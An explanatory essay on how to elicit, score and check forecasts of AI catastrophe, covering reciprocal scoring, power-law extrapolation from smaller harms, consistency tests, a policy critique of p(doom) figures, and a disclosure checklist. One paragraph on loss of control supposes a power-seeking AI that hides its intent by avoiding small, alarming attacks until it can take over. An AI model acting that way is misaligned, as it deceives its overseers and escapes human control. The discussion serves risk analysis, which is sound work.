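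People who underestimate AI progress should probably raise their forecasts of catastrophe, but those errors alone don't justify a very large increase. If progress can only be slow or rapid, LEAP's 2% forecast for 2050 implies a 25% chance of rapid progress, as calculated earlier. A forecaster who doubles that chance to 50% gets a 3% risk of catastrophe, and one who is certain of rapid progress gets 5%. To reach Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, she would have to expect progress beyond the rapid scenario or decide that powerful AI would be more dangerous than she had thought, and test scores are weak evidence of how dangerous it would be.

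Most of the evidence on forecasting skill also covers only a few years. Astral Codex Ten calls a study of 25-year forecasts the "lone bright spot", but that study covers only human forecasters. The ideal test for AI models would be to remove all their knowledge of modern events and ask them to forecast those events. The institute is also using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to learn how likely each outcome was and whether AI forecasters correctly predicted the change's effects. This could show whether models can handle conditional questions, though success at a game would be weak evidence that they can forecast AI catastrophe.

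### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to work hard on a question that may never have a usable answer. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing people with strong forecasting records into two groups that don't communicate. Each person earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. She can't see that group's forecasts, but she knows its members are skilled and face the same incentive, so her best guess at their answer should be her best guess at the truth.

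Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can settle on a poorly researched answer. In one example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree. A lazy answer is zero, a quick web search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. They could win by agreeing on any of these, but if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they must answer 500 million to win. This solution assumes that everyone who works hard enough reaches the same answer. In the 2022 tournament, experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI still differed about eightfold after months of work.

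Reciprocal scoring did well on ordinary questions in the experiment with members of the public mentioned earlier. Karger and colleagues asked about Covid-19 cases, the weather, oil prices and similar topics, and every question resolved within a month. Median error was −0.53 with accuracy scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with no scoring, measured in standard deviations from the unscored group's average (lower is better). On a second measure, which also took account of the ranges people gave, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy scoring.

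In a second study in August 2020, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They were much less successful at predicting total deaths. Their combined median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. This suggests that separate teams can reason alike and still miss something important.

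Reciprocal scoring penalises unusual views, so it can encourage forecasters to hide them. A forecaster who believes 5% but thinks the other group's median will be 0.5% can expect to earn more by writing 0.5%. If everyone with an unusual view does this, the published figures will show an agreement that doesn't exist. After the Covid-19 study, seven of the 19 people who completed a survey admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the average difference was small.

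Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to avoid ignoring rare information. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that nobody finds it is only 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it can expect the other team to know about it. With a team of 12, the chance that nobody finds it is 28%. People also rarely disagree about AI catastrophe because one side hasn't found an article. They usually know the other side's arguments and reject them.

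Publishing the results could also make later answers move closer together without anyone having learned anything about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that anyone who wants to match other forecasters can now start from the medians of the 2022 tournament. A surveyor could check for this by asking each person for her own probability and her prediction of the other group's median, and paying only for the second. The difference between the two would show how far the incentive was pulling answers towards the consensus.

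### Scoring the smaller disasters

Forecasters can also predict AI harms of increasing size, so that outcomes at the lower levels test part of their reasoning. AIRO's models already forecast such a ladder, and Harford notes that its financial losses start at a billion pounds. To get from small disasters to large ones, an analyst needs an assumption about how quickly probability falls as size increases. A common choice is a power law:

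P(at least x deaths) = P(at least 1,000 deaths) × (x / 1,000)^−a

Suppose a disaster with at least 1,000 deaths has a 10% chance. The figures below are illustrative and show how much depends on the exponent:

| Deaths, at least | Exponent −0.5 | Exponent −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 1 million | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| A tenth of humanity | 0.01% | 0.17% |

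Both columns start at the same value, but at LEAP's threshold they differ by a factor of about 15. Even if every disaster followed the curve exactly, it would take about 25 disasters with at least 1,000 deaths each to distinguish the two exponents with reasonable confidence. Analysts will have to use smaller accidents and financial losses, and hope that the same curve holds for larger disasters.

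Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this kind of extrapolation works for asteroids. Astronomers have data on thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur. No similar theory connects a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice with an AI system that takes over a country.

LEAP experts' answers suggest they don't think of catastrophe as a scaled-up accident. They gave a 62% chance by 2050 to an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and 2% to an AI catastrophe. If the smaller event always involved at least 50 deaths, these figures would imply an exponent of about −0.2. But some of those events would cause $100 billion in damage and kill fewer than 50 people, so the chance of 50 deaths is below 62% and the curve for deaths must fall even more slowly. With an exponent of −0.5, a 62% chance of 50 deaths would imply only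 about a 0.015% chance of catastrophe. Either the experts expect the worst disasters to happen differently from small ones, or their 2% is much too high.

Loss of control is a good reason to expect a difference. An AI system seeking power might avoid any small attack that would alert people, and then face few limits once it had taken over. Suppose we add a 1% chance of such a takeover to the column with the steeper curve. The probability of an AI catastrophe rises from 0.01% to about 1%, but the probability of at least 1,000 deaths rises only from 10% to about 11%. We could almost never detect that change from a record of small disasters. The curve could also overstate the risk, because a disaster that killed 10,000 people might lead to rules that prevent a larger one.

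Scores on smaller harms are therefore most useful for judging forecasts of catastrophe from misuse and accidents. A forecaster who repeatedly overestimates cyberattack losses has probably overestimated the probability of extreme cyberattacks too, but judging her estimate for loss of control requires separate evidence.

### Answers that contradict each other

Some errors can be found without knowing any outcomes. Extending the deadline or lowering the death threshold can't make a catastrophe less likely, and the probabilities of a scenario's parts must be consistent with the probability of the whole scenario.

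These tests catch real mistakes. Karger and colleagues excluded 72 of their 1,479 survey respondents for giving logically impossible answers to at least two questions. For example, a respondent might give a 5% chance of fewer than 500 cases and a 25% chance of fewer than 400.

An analyst has to check that the two questions describe nested events. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a post comparing questions on forecasting sites, found a higher probability for a disaster with a million deaths than for one with 100,000. The question about a million deaths also counted economic damage and malicious use of AI, so the forecasters weren't necessarily inconsistent.

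If the same people give probabilities of catastrophe by 2030 and by 2050, the group's median can be lower for 2050 only if at least one person mistakenly gave the later date a lower probability. But the medians for separate pathways don't have to add up to the median for the total, even if every individual's answers do.

A correction can make a panel's forecasts contradict each other. Suppose an analyst lowers the panel's probability of a catastrophe by 2050 from 6% to 4.2% but leaves its probability of one by 2040 at 5%. The 2050 probability can't be lower, because it includes any catastrophe that happens by 2040, so she needs to correct all the answers together.

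Forecasts can also pass every test and still imply something surprising. At its launch, AIRO put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% within a year and 0.47% by the end of 2030. That implies an average risk of about 0.14% a year after the first year, or 14 times the first-year risk. Such a rise is possible if AI is improving quickly, but the forecasts should include an explanation for it.

Consistency is only a minimum standard. Someone who answers 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% for three successive dates is as consistent as someone who answers 1%, 10% and 50%.

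### Whether these numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these checks can make forecasts of extinction from AI reliable enough for governments. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to a reference class (a set of similar past cases), such as accidents among drivers in the same city. A scientist can point to a well-tested theory. A forecaster who has neither can point to her record on similar questions. They argue that estimates of AI extinction risk have none of these three kinds of support.

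Proposed reference classes include other alleged extinction threats and what happened to other intelligent species. Freitas Groff (2023) considers both in *AI Reference Classes*, but gives reasons to distrust the comparison with species, because those species may have died out for reasons unlike those in an AI-caused extinction, and superhuman AI may differ fundamentally from any animal. Narayanan and Kapoor think such comparisons offer no information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

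They also argue that a good record can hide large errors about rare events. Two forecasters might both know the true probability of every event and report it, except that one never answers below 1%. If they answered different sets of ordinary questions, the better forecaster would need about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

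Those numbers depend heavily on the set-up. About a thousand questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones, all about events with less than a 1% chance. But a forecaster's accuracy on other rare events might not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a separate political argument, that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, especially when some people bear much more of the burden than others. They give the example of a ban on openly releasing AI models. They don't think a company should have to give up its business because a panel's hunch was 3% rather than 0.3%. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

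In the October 2026 preface to the reissued essay, they add that they aren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

The usual reply is that a government can't avoid judging the probability, because its decisions imply one. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and the government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.5%. A government that accepts the other figures but rejects the measure is acting as if the risk were lower than that. Officials' estimate affects the decision whether or not they write it down, but others can check it only if they do.

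A reader of the original essay similarly objected that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions, it is also too uncertain to justify confidence that restrictions are unnecessary. Governments should therefore ask whether their policies would still be sensible if the risk turned out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable principle for laws, but it doesn't show which estimate is more accurate, and it is less useful for deciding how much to spend on research.

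Another reader objected that it is unclear what AI companies are assumed to do in such a forecast. Climate analysts can roughly separate normal business from efforts to cut emissions, but making an AI system controllable is part of making a product that customers want, so there is no obvious "no safety work" world to use as a baseline. This is a strong objection to a bare p(doom), but a surveyor can largely avoid it by asking what would happen with and without a specific policy.

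The critique is strongest against using a single number to justify an expensive restriction, particularly if 1% and 0.01% would lead to different decisions. It is also strong when a survey publishes an average without the reasons behind it. The reply is strongest when a government must decide anyway and only needs to know whether the risk exceeds some threshold, or when it can test parts of the estimate. Stated probabilities have also helped the critics argue their case. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a gap of at least a hundredfold between high answers from AI experts and low ones from superforecasters, and nobody would know about that gap if the participants had only said they were "worried" or "not very worried".

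### What a published estimate should disclose

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and the evidence they considered. For an estimate of AI catastrophe, that should include:

- the full question, with its threshold, deadline, rule for deciding what AI caused and answer format
- what respondents were told to assume about AI progress and government action
- who answered, how the organisers recruited them, how many people declined and who paid for the work
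- the dates of the answers and any major AI incidents shortly before them
- whether respondents had seen other published estimates, and whether the organisers paid them for accuracy, for predicting each other or not at all
- the original answers with their full range, the method of combining them and every later correction
- the group's record on resolved questions, compared with simply predicting no change or continuing the trend, with its record on AI shown separately
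- the same group's probabilities for smaller harms, other dates and separate pathways, including any contradictions
- the main reasons behind high and low answers, and which future events would change them and by how much
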